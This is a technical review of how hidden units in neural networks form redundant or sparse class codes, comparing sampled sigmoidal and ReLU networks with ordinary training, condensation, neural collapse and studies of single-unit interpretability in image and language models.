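In every run, the error fell quickly until the network fitted its labels, and then the prior slowly reshaped the weights while the error stayed close to zero. The speeds differ because of the coefficients in the posterior. With 100 units and a temperature of 0.0001, the summed squared error is multiplied by 1,000,000, the squared readout weights by 100, and the squared incoming weights by 1, so the prior has almost no influence until the error is tiny.

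Codes were already visible at the end of the fast phase. In sigmoidal networks, the slow phase only sharpened them. In ReLU networks, it changed the form of the code, which was not sparse at first and was reduced to three outliers only after the prior had acted for a long time. A ReLU network whose training stopped when the error reached zero would have class-selective units but not the predicted sparse code.

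Noise mattered much more for ReLU units than for sigmoidal ones. Sigmoidal networks could reach the same redundant scheme without noise, and units in the same group then showed no scatter, though from some starting weights a few units ended up with deviating codes. Without noise, ReLU networks did not reach the scheme with three outliers from any of the starting weights that van Meegen and Sompolinsky tried. In these runs, all the units took part in the early scheme, and more of them remained active after the slow phase than with Langevin dynamics.

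The starting weights may also play a part, along with the suspected local minima. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* constructs a case in which one unit starts with a large readout weight relative to its incoming weights, and the others start with the opposite imbalance. That unit learns the feature, and the contributions of the others tend to zero. With a different initial balance, several units share the feature, but the network converges to the same function.

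Weights drawn from van Meegen and Sompolinsky's prior give no unit such an initial advantage. In a network with 120 inputs, every unit begins with incoming weights of length about 11 and readout weights of length about 0.17. A noiseless run started with three deliberately unbalanced units would help distinguish the two explanations. If it reached the sparse scheme, that would at least show that the scheme is stable without noise and that the difficulty is in finding it.

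### Digits and photographs

To study generalization, van Meegen and Sompolinsky trained networks on 100 images of the digits 0, 1 and 2 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The networks had one hidden layer of 100 units, and the target for incorrect classes was −½ in both the sigmoidal and the ReLU network. The sigmoidal units formed groups that responded to one or two digits. The ReLU layer again had three outliers, one for each digit.

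Both schemes carried over to images not used in training. On 100 new images, most sigmoidal units followed their codes, deviating only on certain images. The ReLU outliers were also active only on their own digits. The activation functions partly account for this apparent neatness. A sigmoidal unit's preactivations vary considerably between images of the same digit, but its activation is so close to its limit that the differences disappear. An outlier's preactivations are negative on the other two digits, and ReLU turns them all into zeros.

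The redundant scheme does not require more input components than examples. When van Meegen and Sompolinsky projected the digits onto 50 random directions, which left twice as many examples as components, the sigmoidal units still formed groups that responded to one or two digits.

The codes improved accuracy less than one might expect. On 1,000 new digits, the sampled networks had a lower squared error than a network with random, untrained features, but most of the improvement came from closer agreement between samples. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky found only a slight improvement in the mean prediction of the sigmoidal network, which they count as a limitation of their work.

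CIFAR10 contains small color photographs of ten kinds of object. When networks were trained on 100 grayscale images from three of its classes, the sigmoidal units had the same coding scheme on the training images as on the digits. On new images, the scheme disappeared and the predictions were almost random. This shows more clearly than the digit results that grouping by class on the training set is no evidence that a network has learned to recognize the classes, as one would also expect from the results with random labels.

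A much larger run used all 50,000 training images in color, all ten classes and two hidden layers of 1,000 sigmoidal units. Its accuracy on new images was 0.45, compared with 0.1 for guessing. The last layer had clear codes on the training images, and these persisted to varying degrees on new ones.

The improvement may not be due to the additional data, because this network also had color images, more classes, more units, another layer and a target of −0.1 for the incorrect classes. A convergence check would be most useful for this run, because the network has about four million weights. The preprint has no ReLU run on CIFAR10, so the evidence that sparse coding carries over to new images comes from images of three digits.

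### How well the comparisons isolate the activation function

On the three-class random-label task, the different targets for the incorrect classes, ½ and −½, could in principle cause the contrast between redundant and sparse coding.

Other runs make this unlikely. Sigmoidal coding stayed redundant at every target from 0.1 to 0.5. In a simpler two-class task, van Meegen and Sompolinsky gave linear, sigmoidal and ReLU networks the same targets, 1 and −1, and found analog, redundant and sparse coding, respectively. The contrast is just as clear on digits, which is the best controlled three-class comparison because the number of units, the number of images, the targets, the temperature and the prior are all the same.

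The experiments do not include a ReLU network with positive targets for the incorrect classes. The bulk can produce an output that is the same for every class, so with targets of 1 and ½ it could supply part of the output that the outliers would otherwise produce. Such an experiment would show how much the sparse scheme depends on requiring negative outputs.

The comparison between networks with two hidden layers is weaker because their priors differed. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky set the prior variance of the readout weights to 1/P in sigmoidal networks but to 1/√P in ReLU networks, where P is the number of training examples. On the random-label task, the sigmoidal network had 500 examples and the ReLU network 100, so the variances were 0.002 and 0.1. The sigmoidal network's codes drifted on digits with 100 units per layer and 100 examples, so size can't be the only reason for the difference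 in the first layer. The prior could still explain it, since its variance was ten times smaller than in the ReLU network.

The preprint also defines codes somewhat loosely, with no numerical threshold for when a unit is active on a class. In the journal abstract, van Meegen and Sompolinsky describe coding schemes more broadly, as features for which class membership dominates a unit's response to each input. The exact definition matters little when the readout weights fall into separate peaks. It matters more for the new CIFAR10 images, where codes hold only partly and a stated threshold would let others count them.

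### Why nobody had seen the schemes before

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky considered whether the redundant or sparse schemes came from their weight decay, which depends on the size of the data set, or from their long training with added noise. They settled on the weight decay because runs without noise also produce such schemes.

This argument has gaps. The noiseless runs still included the long training, and ReLU coding becomes sparser during its slow phase. Standard training also differs in other ways, such as whether the output is divided by N and whether the loss is squared error. No experiment in the preprint changes only the prior.

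How unusual the weight decay is depends on how one writes the loss. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky sum the squared error over the training examples, whereas practitioners usually average it. If we divide their whole objective for one hidden layer by the factor in front of the average error, we get

L/P + (T/N) · Σa²/2 + (T/(NP)) · ΣW²/2

where L is the summed error. In this form the weight decay on the readout weights doesn't depend on the number of examples P at all, which is the usual practice. The unusual part is the decay on the incoming weights, which becomes weaker as the data set grows and is P times weaker than the decay on the readout weights. (The noise in Langevin dynamics has to shrink with P as well.) Dependence on data size may therefore matter less than the strength of the decay and the time it has to act.

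The parity experiments of Göring and colleagues are consistent with this interpretation. They used an averaged loss and fixed weight decay, and a few ReLU units specialized even though the task had no classes for them to code.

### Replication

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky wrote in the preprint that they would release their code on GitHub upon publication. As of December 2026, there seems to be no public repository or direct replication. It should still be possible to repeat the smaller experiments, since the preprint gives the network sizes, targets, priors and temperature, and the sampler is part of NumPyro, a freely available software library.

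*Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Göring and colleagues, 2026) is the closest independent parallel to the ReLU result. It also considers noisy training with squared error and a penalty on squared weights, but its method is poorly suited to checking the number of outliers. It describes the layer by the distribution of its units' weights, in which each of the N units counts for only 1/N, so three outliers barely change the distribution in a wide layer. It also replaces ReLU with a smoothed, bounded version, which removes the unlimited growth that outliers depend on.

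The sigmoidal experiments have no counterpart, although they would be easier to check. The theory predicts each group's size as well as its code, and a noiseless run can reach the predicted scheme without sampling.

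## Experiments with ordinary training and other activation functions

Practitioners usually train networks by gradient descent rather than by sampling from a weight posterior. They start from small random weights and compute the gradient on random batches of examples, often using Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. They then keep the version of the network that does best on held-out data. After this training, saturating units (those whose activation has an upper limit) still tend to fall into a few groups, with the units in each group responding alike. ReLU units also specialize, but many more of them do so than the three outliers in the sampled networks.

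### Regression on 25 clusters

The most detailed counts come from *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, in which Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 units. The inputs have 60 components and fall into 25 equally common clusters. In cluster c, component c is close to 1, and the rest of the first 25 are close to 0. The target is a quadratic, cubic, sine or hyperbolic tangent (tanh) function of component 25 + c alone, and each cluster has a fixed function. An accurate network must therefore treat each cluster differently, although the training data contain no cluster labels. The last ten components are irrelevant to the target.

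Each cluster has two relevant directions, its mean μ_c and its predictive direction v_c. For a unit with incoming weights w, the specialization score is

S = max over c of √[(w·μ_c)² + (w·v_c)²] / |w|

A unit with weights of 0.6 on component 3, 0.7 on component 28 and 0.3 on one other component scores 0.95, because nearly all of its weight is on components in cluster 3. Units that score at least 0.9 count as specialized.

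The score describes only the weights, and a specialized unit may still be active on other clusters. Abedsoltan and colleagues therefore add a monosemanticity score M, which is the unit's mean squared activation on its own cluster divided by the sum of its mean squared activations on all clusters. A unit that responds equally to all 25 clusters has M = 0.04. In the table below, "monosemantic" means M is above 1/2.

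The experiments compared four activation functions, none of which has an upper limit: ReLU, GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU), ReGLU and SwiGLU. In ReGLU and SwiGLU, each unit computes two weighted sums and multiplies one by a gate that depends on the other. Such a unit counts as specialized only if both sets of weights align with the same cluster.

| Activation function | Active units | Specialized, share of active | Monosemantic, share of specialized | Specialized units per cluster |
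|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 66% | 24 |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 46% | 13 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 96% | 7 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 72% | 6 |

The figures are averages over three runs on the same data, and the last column is calculated from the others. The "active" units are the smallest set that accounts for 99.9 percent of the layer's total importance, regardless of which units respond to a particular input. A ReLU unit's importance is the size of its readout weight times the length of its incoming weight vector.

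Chance can't explain the specialization. When Abedsoltan and colleagues randomized the weights' orientations but kept their overall lengths, practically no unit reached a score of 0.9 in 5,000 repetitions for each network.

### Copies or a division of labor

The ReLU networks have about 610 specialized units, or 24 per cluster, of which 16 are monosemantic. In the sampled networks, one outlier per class was enough. Part of this difference comes from the task rather than from duplication. In the three-class task, the target was constant within each class, so a single unit could supply it. Here the target follows a curve, which a ReLU network can only approximate with straight pieces, and each unit adds one kink where two pieces meet.

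The number of straight pieces needed to fit the curve gives a rough estimate of how many units this takes. The quadratic curve is (t² − 1)/√2, and the labels contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. Matching the curve between −3 and 3 to within the noise takes 10 to 15 pieces. The trained ReLU networks had a mean squared error of 0.004 on the training data, ten times the noise variance. At that error, five to nine pieces are enough for the quadratic, though a cubic needs more.

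So a cluster probably has more ReLU units than it needs, but they are not 24 copies of one unit. The specialization score can't show how many are true copies, because it doesn't depend on the thresholds, which determine where the kinks are.

All the counts come from a single width, so it is also unclear whether 24 units out of 4,096 should be called redundant. With 8,192 units, redundant coding would give about 48 specialized units per cluster, while sparse coding would still give about 24.

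The other ReLU units don't resemble the bulk of the sampled networks either. Two thirds of the active units score below 0.7 on specialization, yet together they account for much of the layer's importance. Removing the 217 least important units raised the error on new data from 0.054 to 0.085, although refitting the readout weights restored the original accuracy. In the GELU networks, by contrast, about a tenth of the layer accounts for nearly all the importance. ReLU and GELU both lack an upper limit, so that property can't explain this difference.

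A second experiment used 50 clusters in 40 dimensions, with means and predictive directions that were no longer orthogonal across clusters. About 15 ReLU units per cluster specialized, and 99.5 percent of them were monosemantic. When the target depended on three directions per cluster, the figures were 16 units and 99.8 percent. The large number of specialized ReLU units therefore extends beyond the first data set, but the monosemantic share varies a good deal.

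### Why ordinary training leaves many ReLU units

The loss is not the reason, since Abedsoltan et al. and van Meegen and Sompolinsky both used squared error. Lazy learning is not the reason either, because the clustered-regression networks started from very small weights and their outputs include a factor of 1/N.

Weight decay is a better candidate. In van Meegen and Sompolinsky's ReLU networks, the code shrank to three outliers mainly because of the prior's slow action. Abedsoltan and colleagues chose the strength of the decay by its effect on validation error, settling on 10⁻⁶ for the 25-cluster networks and no decay for the ReLU networks with 50 clusters. If the decay shrinks the weights directly, as in the common AdamW variant of Adam, a strength of 10⁻⁶ would shrink them by only about 0.03 percent in total over even the longest run.

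Almost all the specialized units in those networks were monosemantic. ReLU units can therefore specialize without a Gaussian prior, but training without one does not reduce the number of specialized units afterwards.

The kind of noise probably matters too, since by the earlier count, fluctuations of the weights favor one large ReLU unit over several small ones. Ordinary training has noise from its random batches, but each batch here contained 4,096 examples and the learning rate fell to a hundredth of its initial value, so this noise does little to favor one unit over several. No experiment has yet separated the two explanations. One could, for example, add stronger weight decay to these networks in some runs and Langevin noise in others.

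The start of training also favors many units. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* proves that ReLU units specialize by analyzing how strongly a unit's activation correlates with the target. For the cubic target in the proof, this correlation is a sum of one term per cluster, each roughly proportional to bρ³, where b is the overlap of the unit's direction with the cluster's mean and ρ is its overlap with the predictive direction. If a unit divides its weight evenly between two clusters, b and ρ each shrink by a factor of √2. Each term then falls to a quarter, and the two sum to only about half of what a single cluster gives. A mixed direction is therefore unstable, and the unit turns toward one cluster.

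The cluster a unit turns toward depends on the unit's random initial direction, and every cluster is equally likely. With 4,096 units and 25 clusters, each cluster would get about 164 units, and doubling the layer's width would double that number. This is redundant coding by the definition used for class codes, even though the units are ReLUs.

The theorem covers only an early stage of training, when the weights and the output are still close to zero. The trained networks had 24 specialized units per cluster instead of 164, so later training may undo much of the early specialization. However, the data in the theorem also differ from those in the experiment.

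### Accuracy with limited data

Abedsoltan and colleagues also asked whether specialization helps a network learn from fewer examples. They compared their networks with kernel methods, which predict from an input's similarity to the training examples. One of these, the Recursive Feature Machine, also learns which input directions matter, but it uses the same directions for every input.

The Recursive Feature Machine did about as well as the networks with one or two clusters, but worse with 10 or 50. With enough data, the networks outperformed a set of ordinary kernel predictors that each handled one true cluster, and they nearly matched a set of Recursive Feature Machines divided the same way.

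The hidden layer contains the cluster structure. Abedsoltan and colleagues grouped inputs by which ReLU units contributed to the output, using the number of clusters but not the true assignments. They fitted a separate Recursive Feature Machine to each group. Together, these machines made better predictions than a single machine fitted to all the data, and their predictions approached those based on the true clusters.

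This doesn't show that the specialized units are responsible for the accuracy, because the sorting used all the active units. Activation functions with a larger share of specialized units also weren't always more accurate. In the 50-cluster experiment, SwiGLU had the lowest error on new data (0.004, compared with 0.011 for ReGLU), but only 40 percent of its active units were specialized, compared with 75 percent for ReGLU.

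A second theorem shows that, as the number of clusters K grows, a ReLU network can learn the task with a number of examples that grows as K⁷, while a kernel method or Recursive Feature Machine fails if its number of examples grows only as a fixed power of K, however large the power. The proof constructs a network of specialized units arranged in pairs, where the two units in a pair cancel each other on every cluster except their own. It then shows that the best-fitting network within a limit on the weights predicts well.

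But the theorem takes this best-fitting network as given. It doesn't show that gradient descent finds the network or that its units must be specialized. The two theorems therefore don't connect early specialization to the accuracy of a fully trained network.

### Tanh and ReLU units on the same task

The clustered-regression experiments had no saturating units. The most direct comparison under ordinary training is an older study, *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024). It used four clusters of inputs in random directions, two for each of two classes, and networks with one hidden layer of either tanh or ReLU units. The readout weights were fixed at +1 or −1, but the main results were the same when these weights were trained.

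In the tanh networks, all units aligned with the direction that separates the two classes. Units with the same readout weight came to respond alike, as in redundant coding. The ReLU units were more varied, with some responding to a whole class and others mainly to one of its two clusters.

Alleman and colleagues attribute the difference to how an input changes a unit's incoming weights. For a given remaining error and readout weight, the size of the change is proportional to the slope of the activation function at that input. Suppose a unit with a positive readout weight has a preactivation of 2 on one cluster of its class and −0.5 on the other. For a ReLU unit, the slopes are 1 and 0, so only the first cluster changes the weights, and the unit's initial preference for that cluster grows. For a tanh unit, the slopes are 0.07 and 0.79, so the second cluster changes the weights 11 times as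 strongly as the first, and the preference shrinks.

The difference between tanh and ReLU networks could be due either to tanh leveling off at both ends or to its symmetry around zero. To distinguish these explanations, Alleman and colleagues tried a ReLU that stops rising at 1. Networks with this activation function behaved almost exactly like tanh networks, although it is no more symmetric near zero than ordinary ReLU. Moving the kink of an ordinary ReLU away from zero had only a modest effect.

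This is the best evidence from ordinary training that an upper limit on the activation makes units share responses. In Alleman and colleagues' account, the limit does this by weakening the influence on training of inputs that already drive a unit strongly. The mechanism in the mean-field theory is slightly different, because there the limit discourages solutions in which a few units produce the output alone, but it also leads to groups of units with the same response.

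Tanh units also specialize to clusters when the two clusters of each class lie at opposite corners of a square, so that no single direction separates the classes. With enough noise in the training inputs, tanh networks switch abruptly to representations like those of ReLU networks. The difference between tanh and ReLU networks also appeared in networks with 5 or 10 hidden layers and in image classifiers, though its size varied.

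For ReLU units, the results support specialization but not sparse coding. Fixed readout weights would have prevented outliers, much as in the soft committee machine. The check with trainable readout weights compared summary measures of the representation, which give little information about how many units carry it.

### Sigmoidal units without groups

An upper limit is not enough to produce redundant groups, as an example from neuroscience shows. Mastrogiuseppe, Hiratani and Latham, in *Evolution of neural activity in circuits bridging sensory and abstract knowledge*, trained a layer of sigmoidal units by gradient descent to sort 20 stimuli into two categories. The stimuli were random and orthogonal, much like the inputs in the three-class task. After training, the activation of unit i on stimulus s was approximately

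yᵢ(s) = initial activation + c(s)·dᵢ

where c(s) has about the same value for all stimuli in a category. The factor dᵢ is roughly proportional to the unit's readout weight before training. A unit whose initial readout weight is five times another's therefore ends up separating the categories about five times as strongly.

Random initial weights cover a continuous range, so the units' selectivity does too. This is closer to analog coding than to redundant coding. It happens because the layer has far more units than there are stimuli and the weights start at an ordinary size. These conditions put the network in or near the lazy regime, which the theory of redundant groups excludes.

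The shape of the sigmoidal function still affects how a unit's responses to the two categories change during training. The responses tend to move in the same direction when the threshold is high and the slope is steep, and in opposite directions when the threshold is low and the slope is gentle. Training on more stimuli also favors opposite changes.

In a harder version of the task, the category of a stimulus depended on a context cue. Some units became selective for category alone and others for both category and context, but none for context alone. Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues write that the initial activity breaks the symmetry among the units. This is a weaker kind of symmetry breaking than in the sampled networks, since it needs no barrier to keep the units apart.

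### Condensation

Research on condensation offers a general explanation for why many units end up doing the same thing. Condensation, a term from Zhi-Qin John Xu's group, is the tendency of units in a layer to gather into groups with similar outputs. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) measures it by the cosine similarity between units' incoming weights, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions.

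The basic explanation is that, by permutation symmetry, all units in a layer follow the same equation of motion. If that equation has only a few stable end points, many units must share one. For example, with 100 units and four end points, at least one end point attracts 25 or more units.

The process is easiest to see when the initial weights are very small. The output is then close to zero and the error nearly equals the target, so all units respond to the same signal and barely affect each other. In experiments, the units gathered along at most 2p directions, where p is the order of the activation function's first nonzero derivative at zero. Tanh is nearly linear near zero, so p is 1 and the units gather along one pair of opposite directions. For x·tanh(x), which is nearly quadratic there, p is 2 and there are two such pairs.

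ReLU units also align with a limited set of directions before the error starts to fall, even though ReLU has no derivative at zero. The number of groups usually grows as training continues. The overview illustrates this with 100 ReLU units that learn a sum of four ReLU functions of a single input.

Condensation requires initial weights below a certain size. If all weights in a layer of width N start with a standard deviation of N^(−γ), the units condense when γ is above 1/2, and learning is lazy when it is below. Common default settings, which use γ = 1/2, are right at the boundary, as is the scaling by 1/N with initial weights of order 1. The clustered-regression networks started with much smaller weights, and the early specialization in the theorem about them is a form of condensation in which each cluster supplies its own directions. Dropout, which switches off random units during training,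 can also cause condensation, even with large initial weights.

For ReLU units, condensation produces exact duplicates. For example, a unit with incoming weights w and readout weight 3 and a unit with incoming weights 2w and readout weight 1 together compute the same function as one unit with incoming weights w and readout weight 5. Merging tanh units this way is only approximate, unless their incoming weights also have the same length.

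Gradient descent has no general tendency to remove such duplicates. If the gradient is zero in a narrow network, replacing one unit with two copies that divide its readout weight between them gives a wider network whose gradient is also zero. The wider network may be at a saddle point, from which training can continue, but the two copies need not merge.

Weight decay doesn't change this. In the experiment with 200 ReLU units described earlier, the target was a sum of two ReLU functions. Xu and colleagues tracked two groups of units and found that the spread of directions within each group shrank roughly exponentially, but neither group was reduced to a single unit. They also prove that for n data points with a single input component, at most 4n directions can attract units at any moment. This limit doesn't depend on the width of the layer, so adding units makes the groups larger without raising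 the maximum number of groups.

Condensed units are more alike than units that merely share a code. In the threshold example from the mean-field theory, with 500 orthogonal inputs of 520 components each, the incoming weights of two units with the same code have a cosine similarity of only about 0.6, because noise in the posterior makes them differ. Condensation therefore more closely resembles van Meegen and Sompolinsky's noiseless sigmoidal runs.

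### Where the redundant and sparse split holds

Results from ordinary training of non-lazy feedforward networks agree fairly well with the prediction that saturating units form redundant groups. In both Alleman and colleagues' tanh networks and the condensed tanh layers, many units share a few responses. The capped ReLU experiment also suggests that the upper limit causes this grouping.

Recurrent networks, in which units also send their outputs back to one another, only partly fit this pattern. When they learn many tasks at once, units whose output has no upper limit tend to form many clusters that serve different tasks, while tanh units mostly take part in all the tasks. But Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, found that sigmoidal networks resembled ReLU networks in both population activity and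 the responses of single units, while tanh networks differed from both. They trained 100 networks for each combination of activation function and connectivity rule and compared the best 50.

In one task, the networks had to use either the motion or the color of a stimulus, depending on a cue. ReLU and sigmoidal networks suppressed the units for the irrelevant feature. Tanh networks instead drove those units to their upper limit, where the stimulus could no longer change their output. The responses of tanh units formed one large central cluster with a few distant outliers, while those of ReLU and sigmoidal units spread along continuous arms.

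One possible reason is that a sigmoidal unit behaves much like a smooth ReLU when it stays well below its upper limit. Like a silent ReLU unit, a silent sigmoidal unit also contributes nothing to the next step, whereas a tanh unit contributes as much at its lower limit as at its upper limit, with the opposite sign. The effect of an upper limit therefore seems to depend on whether training pushes the units to that limit.

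There is much less evidence for sparse groups of ReLU units than for redundant groups of sigmoidal units. None of these experiments with ordinary training produced a ReLU layer in which one unit per class or cluster produced nearly all of the layer's output. The clustered-regression networks had about two dozen specialized units per cluster, and condensed ReLU layers have groups of interchangeable units. This agrees with van Meegen and Sompolinsky's noiseless runs, which never reached the scheme with three outliers. ReLU units specialize reliably under ordinary training, but so far only long training with both added noise and a strong enough prior has reduced the number of specialized units to a handful.

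## Observations of large image and language models

Most large networks use units whose output has no upper limit, either ReLU or a smooth variant of it. Applied directly to these networks, the mean-field theory would therefore predict that a few units perform each task. Researchers investigating other questions have removed units from such networks at random, measured the geometry of the last layer and studied what single units respond to.

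### Random subsets of wide image classifiers

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, asked why classifiers keep improving with width after they are wide enough to fit every training image. They trained a fully connected network to tell odd digits from even ones, and three convolutional designs on larger sets of classes. Wide-ResNet-28 and DenseNet40 were trained on CIFAR10, and Wide-ResNet-28 was also trained on CIFAR100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The third design, ResNet50, was trained on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. A convolutional network applies each filter, a set of weights, at every position in an image. Each last-layer unit in the Wide-ResNets is the average of one filter's activations over all positions.

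In the main test, Doimo and colleagues picked w units of the last hidden layer at random, set all the others to zero and measured the error without retraining. They repeated this 500 times for each w. Removing most units from a redundant layer shrinks all the outputs by a similar factor, which hardly affects the prediction, because that depends only on which output is largest.

Above a certain size, a random subset of w units did about as well as a complete network whose last layer had that width. Its error exceeded that of an ensemble of 20 full networks by an amount proportional to w^(−1/2), so four times as many units halved the excess. The threshold was about 50 of 512 units for digits, 100 of 512 for CIFAR10 and 200 of 1,024 for CIFAR100, though elsewhere in the paper the last two are 64 and 128. Each layer could thus be divided into five to ten separate subsets, which Doimo and colleagues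 call clones, each able to classify nearly all the training images.

Doimo and colleagues also used a linear map to predict the activations of the whole layer from those of a subset of its units. Above the threshold, the prediction was almost perfect, and the small remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated between units. They conclude that clones carry the same information and differ only by independent noise, which a wide network averages away.

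In the Wide-ResNets, accuracy on new images rose with width, but more and more slowly:

| Units in the last hidden layer | Accuracy on CIFAR10 | Accuracy on CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 93.4% | 70.4% |
| 128 | 95.2% | 75.7% |
| 256 | 95.9% | 79.6% |
| 512 | 96.1% | 80.8% |
| 1,024 | not given | 81.9% |

The table compares networks whose layers all widen together. When Doimo and colleagues widened only the last layer of a narrow network, the network's accuracy barely changed. When they held the last layer of a DenseNet at 128 units and widened the layers before it, 16 random units from the last layer were enough to fit the training set. Redundancy in the last layer therefore depends on the width of the whole network.

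Whether clones form also depends on training. A Wide-ResNet on CIFAR10 reached zero training error around epoch 160 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). Random subsets of 128 units reached the same training error over the next 20 epochs, while the error on new images fell slightly. The same network never formed clones when trained without weight decay. No ResNet50 trained on ImageNet formed them either. The widest had 8,192 units in its last layer but still misclassified about 8 percent of its training images, and even 4,096 of its units could not fully reconstruct the rest. The thesis *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) includes the same account of clones as a chapter.

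### Why these layers are not sparse

Standard Wide-ResNets and DenseNets use ReLUs, so they are directly relevant to the predicted split. Suppose a layer of 512 units had ten outliers, each carrying one CIFAR10 class. A random subset of 100 units would contain two of the outliers on average, and all ten only about once in 18 million draws. Most subsets of that size would therefore misclassify most of the training images, but the subsets actually tested misclassified hardly any. These last layers are clearly not sparse in van Meegen and Sompolinsky's sense.

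It is harder to tell whether the units are redundant in the sense of sharing codes, because a clone is a random subset whose members need not share one. A layer with a few widely shared codes would pass all the tests, because any large subset would include every code. A layer with analog coding, in which each unit mixes the same 20 features in its own random proportions, would also pass, because one can recover all 20 features from 100 such units, and every other unit's activity from those features. Telling the two apart requires looking at the class averages of single units. Doimo and colleagues published their code, so others could do this on retrained networks.

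Surprisingly, weight decay was necessary for redundancy in the Wide-ResNets, whereas the corresponding prior in the sampled ReLU networks slowly reduced the number of units that carried the classes. Batch normalization, a standard component of these architectures, may be one reason. It brings every unit's preactivations to a common scale and then multiplies them by a trainable factor, so longer incoming weights can't make a unit an outlier. If the trainable factor changes little, the network can increase an output only through the readout weights, and the penalty on their squares favors sharing the output among units, as it does for saturating units. This explanation is a conjecture, and the two settings also differ in the loss, the noise and the length of training.

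### Neural collapse

Training past zero error has another effect on the last layer. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described four changes that emerge together in image classifiers at this stage and named them neural collapse:

1. The activations for all training images of a class converge on their class mean (variability collapse).
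2. The class means, measured from their common average, become equally long and point as far away from one another as possible.
3. The readout weights for each class align with that class's mean.
4. The network's decision comes down to choosing the class with the nearest mean.

With C equally common classes, the cosine of the angle between any two centered means approaches −1/(C − 1), so the angle approaches 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 for ten. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) cites later studies of collapse in regularized ResNets and transformers, and under squared error, the loss used in van Meegen and Sompolinsky's networks.

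Like the kernel, neural collapse doesn't determine which units carry the class means, because rotating the activations and the readout weights together preserves it. Three layers of 600 units illustrate this:

| Active units | Activation when active | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per class, the rest silent | 14.1 | Sparse |
| 200 units for each of the codes 1-0-0, 0-1-0 and 0-0-1 | 1 | Redundant |
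| 200 units for each of the codes 1-1-0, 1-0-1 and 0-1-1 | 1 | Redundant |

In all three layers, the centered class means have length 11.5 and lie 120 degrees apart. ReLU units could form any of these layers, so collapse in a ReLU classifier is not evidence for either form of coding.

Coding schemes don't require collapse either. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky's sampled networks violate its first property, variability collapse, because each unit's activation still varies within a class. In the ReLU network with 500 units, the variance of a bulk unit's activation is about 0.34 before training, and training changes it little. The 497 bulk units therefore add about 170 to the squared distance between an input's activations and its class mean. The squared distance between the mean of the first class and the average of the three class means is about 640. Both squared distances grow in proportion to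 the width, so a wider layer would be no closer to collapse.

The noise, rather than the coding scheme, seems to cause the scatter among units with the same code. In the noiseless sigmoidal runs, these units had no scatter, as one would expect if the activations had collapsed.

Collapse may also explain part of Doimo and colleagues' evidence more simply. In a fully collapsed layer with ten classes, each unit has only ten possible activations on the training images, one per class. Ten units with sufficiently different responses are enough to predict all the others, whatever their codes. Doimo and colleagues attribute the good reconstruction to the small number of directions in which the activations vary, which they estimate at 12 for CIFAR10 and 14 for CIFAR100.

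### Copies or finer concepts in wider networks

The additional units in a wider layer can copy existing units or take on new roles. Evidence for new roles comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published in October 2026 by Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an older image classifier, with architectural changes meant to help its deep layers learn. Almost none of the last-layer units in the original network were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 percent in the improved one.

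Cammarata trained versions of this network that differed in size by a factor of 300. In small versions, a single unit covered many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate units for specific kinds. This fits the absence of clones in the ImageNet ResNets. Until a network has learned all it can from its training images, additional units have something new to represent. The comparison is loose because Cammarata judged what single units respond to, while Doimo and colleagues measured what random subsets of units can predict.

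*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that explanations of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, are more complete and easier to understand when they use principal components instead of single units. Each principal component is a weighted mixture of many units, chosen to capture as much of the variation in their activations as possible.

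### The main job of a language-model unit

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Current models are transformers, which alternate between blocks that pass information from token to token and fully connected blocks that process each token separately. The hidden units of the fully connected blocks are the closest counterpart to the units in the theory. In many models these units use SwiGLU, so their activations can be strongly positive or negative. Cammarata counts these two directions separately and calls them poles.

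In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. What counts as one job is a matter of judgment. During training, for example, one unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". Cammarata treats this as one job that branched out, though the last phrase doesn't contain the original letters. The 90 percent estimate also depends on how many weak activations one includes, and Cammarata warns against taking it too literally.

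In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only 1.7 percent of units interpretable, far below the 90 percent figure, but it studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 units from GPT-2 XL. The model's weights have not changed, so most of the increase from 1.7 to 90 percent must come from better tools and different criteria.

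IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers Cammarata's definition of a single meaning too loose and thinks several of the examples still look polysemantic. Nanda also doubts that a good description of part of what a unit does guarantees a full account of the unit.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in Goodfire's technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many fully connected blocks, called experts. They traced what drives each unit and how later units use its output, then grouped these patterns into modes. Most units had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, although some were polysemantic. To test descriptions more formally,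 they gave another model only a written description of a unit, and it could tell passages that activate the unit from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

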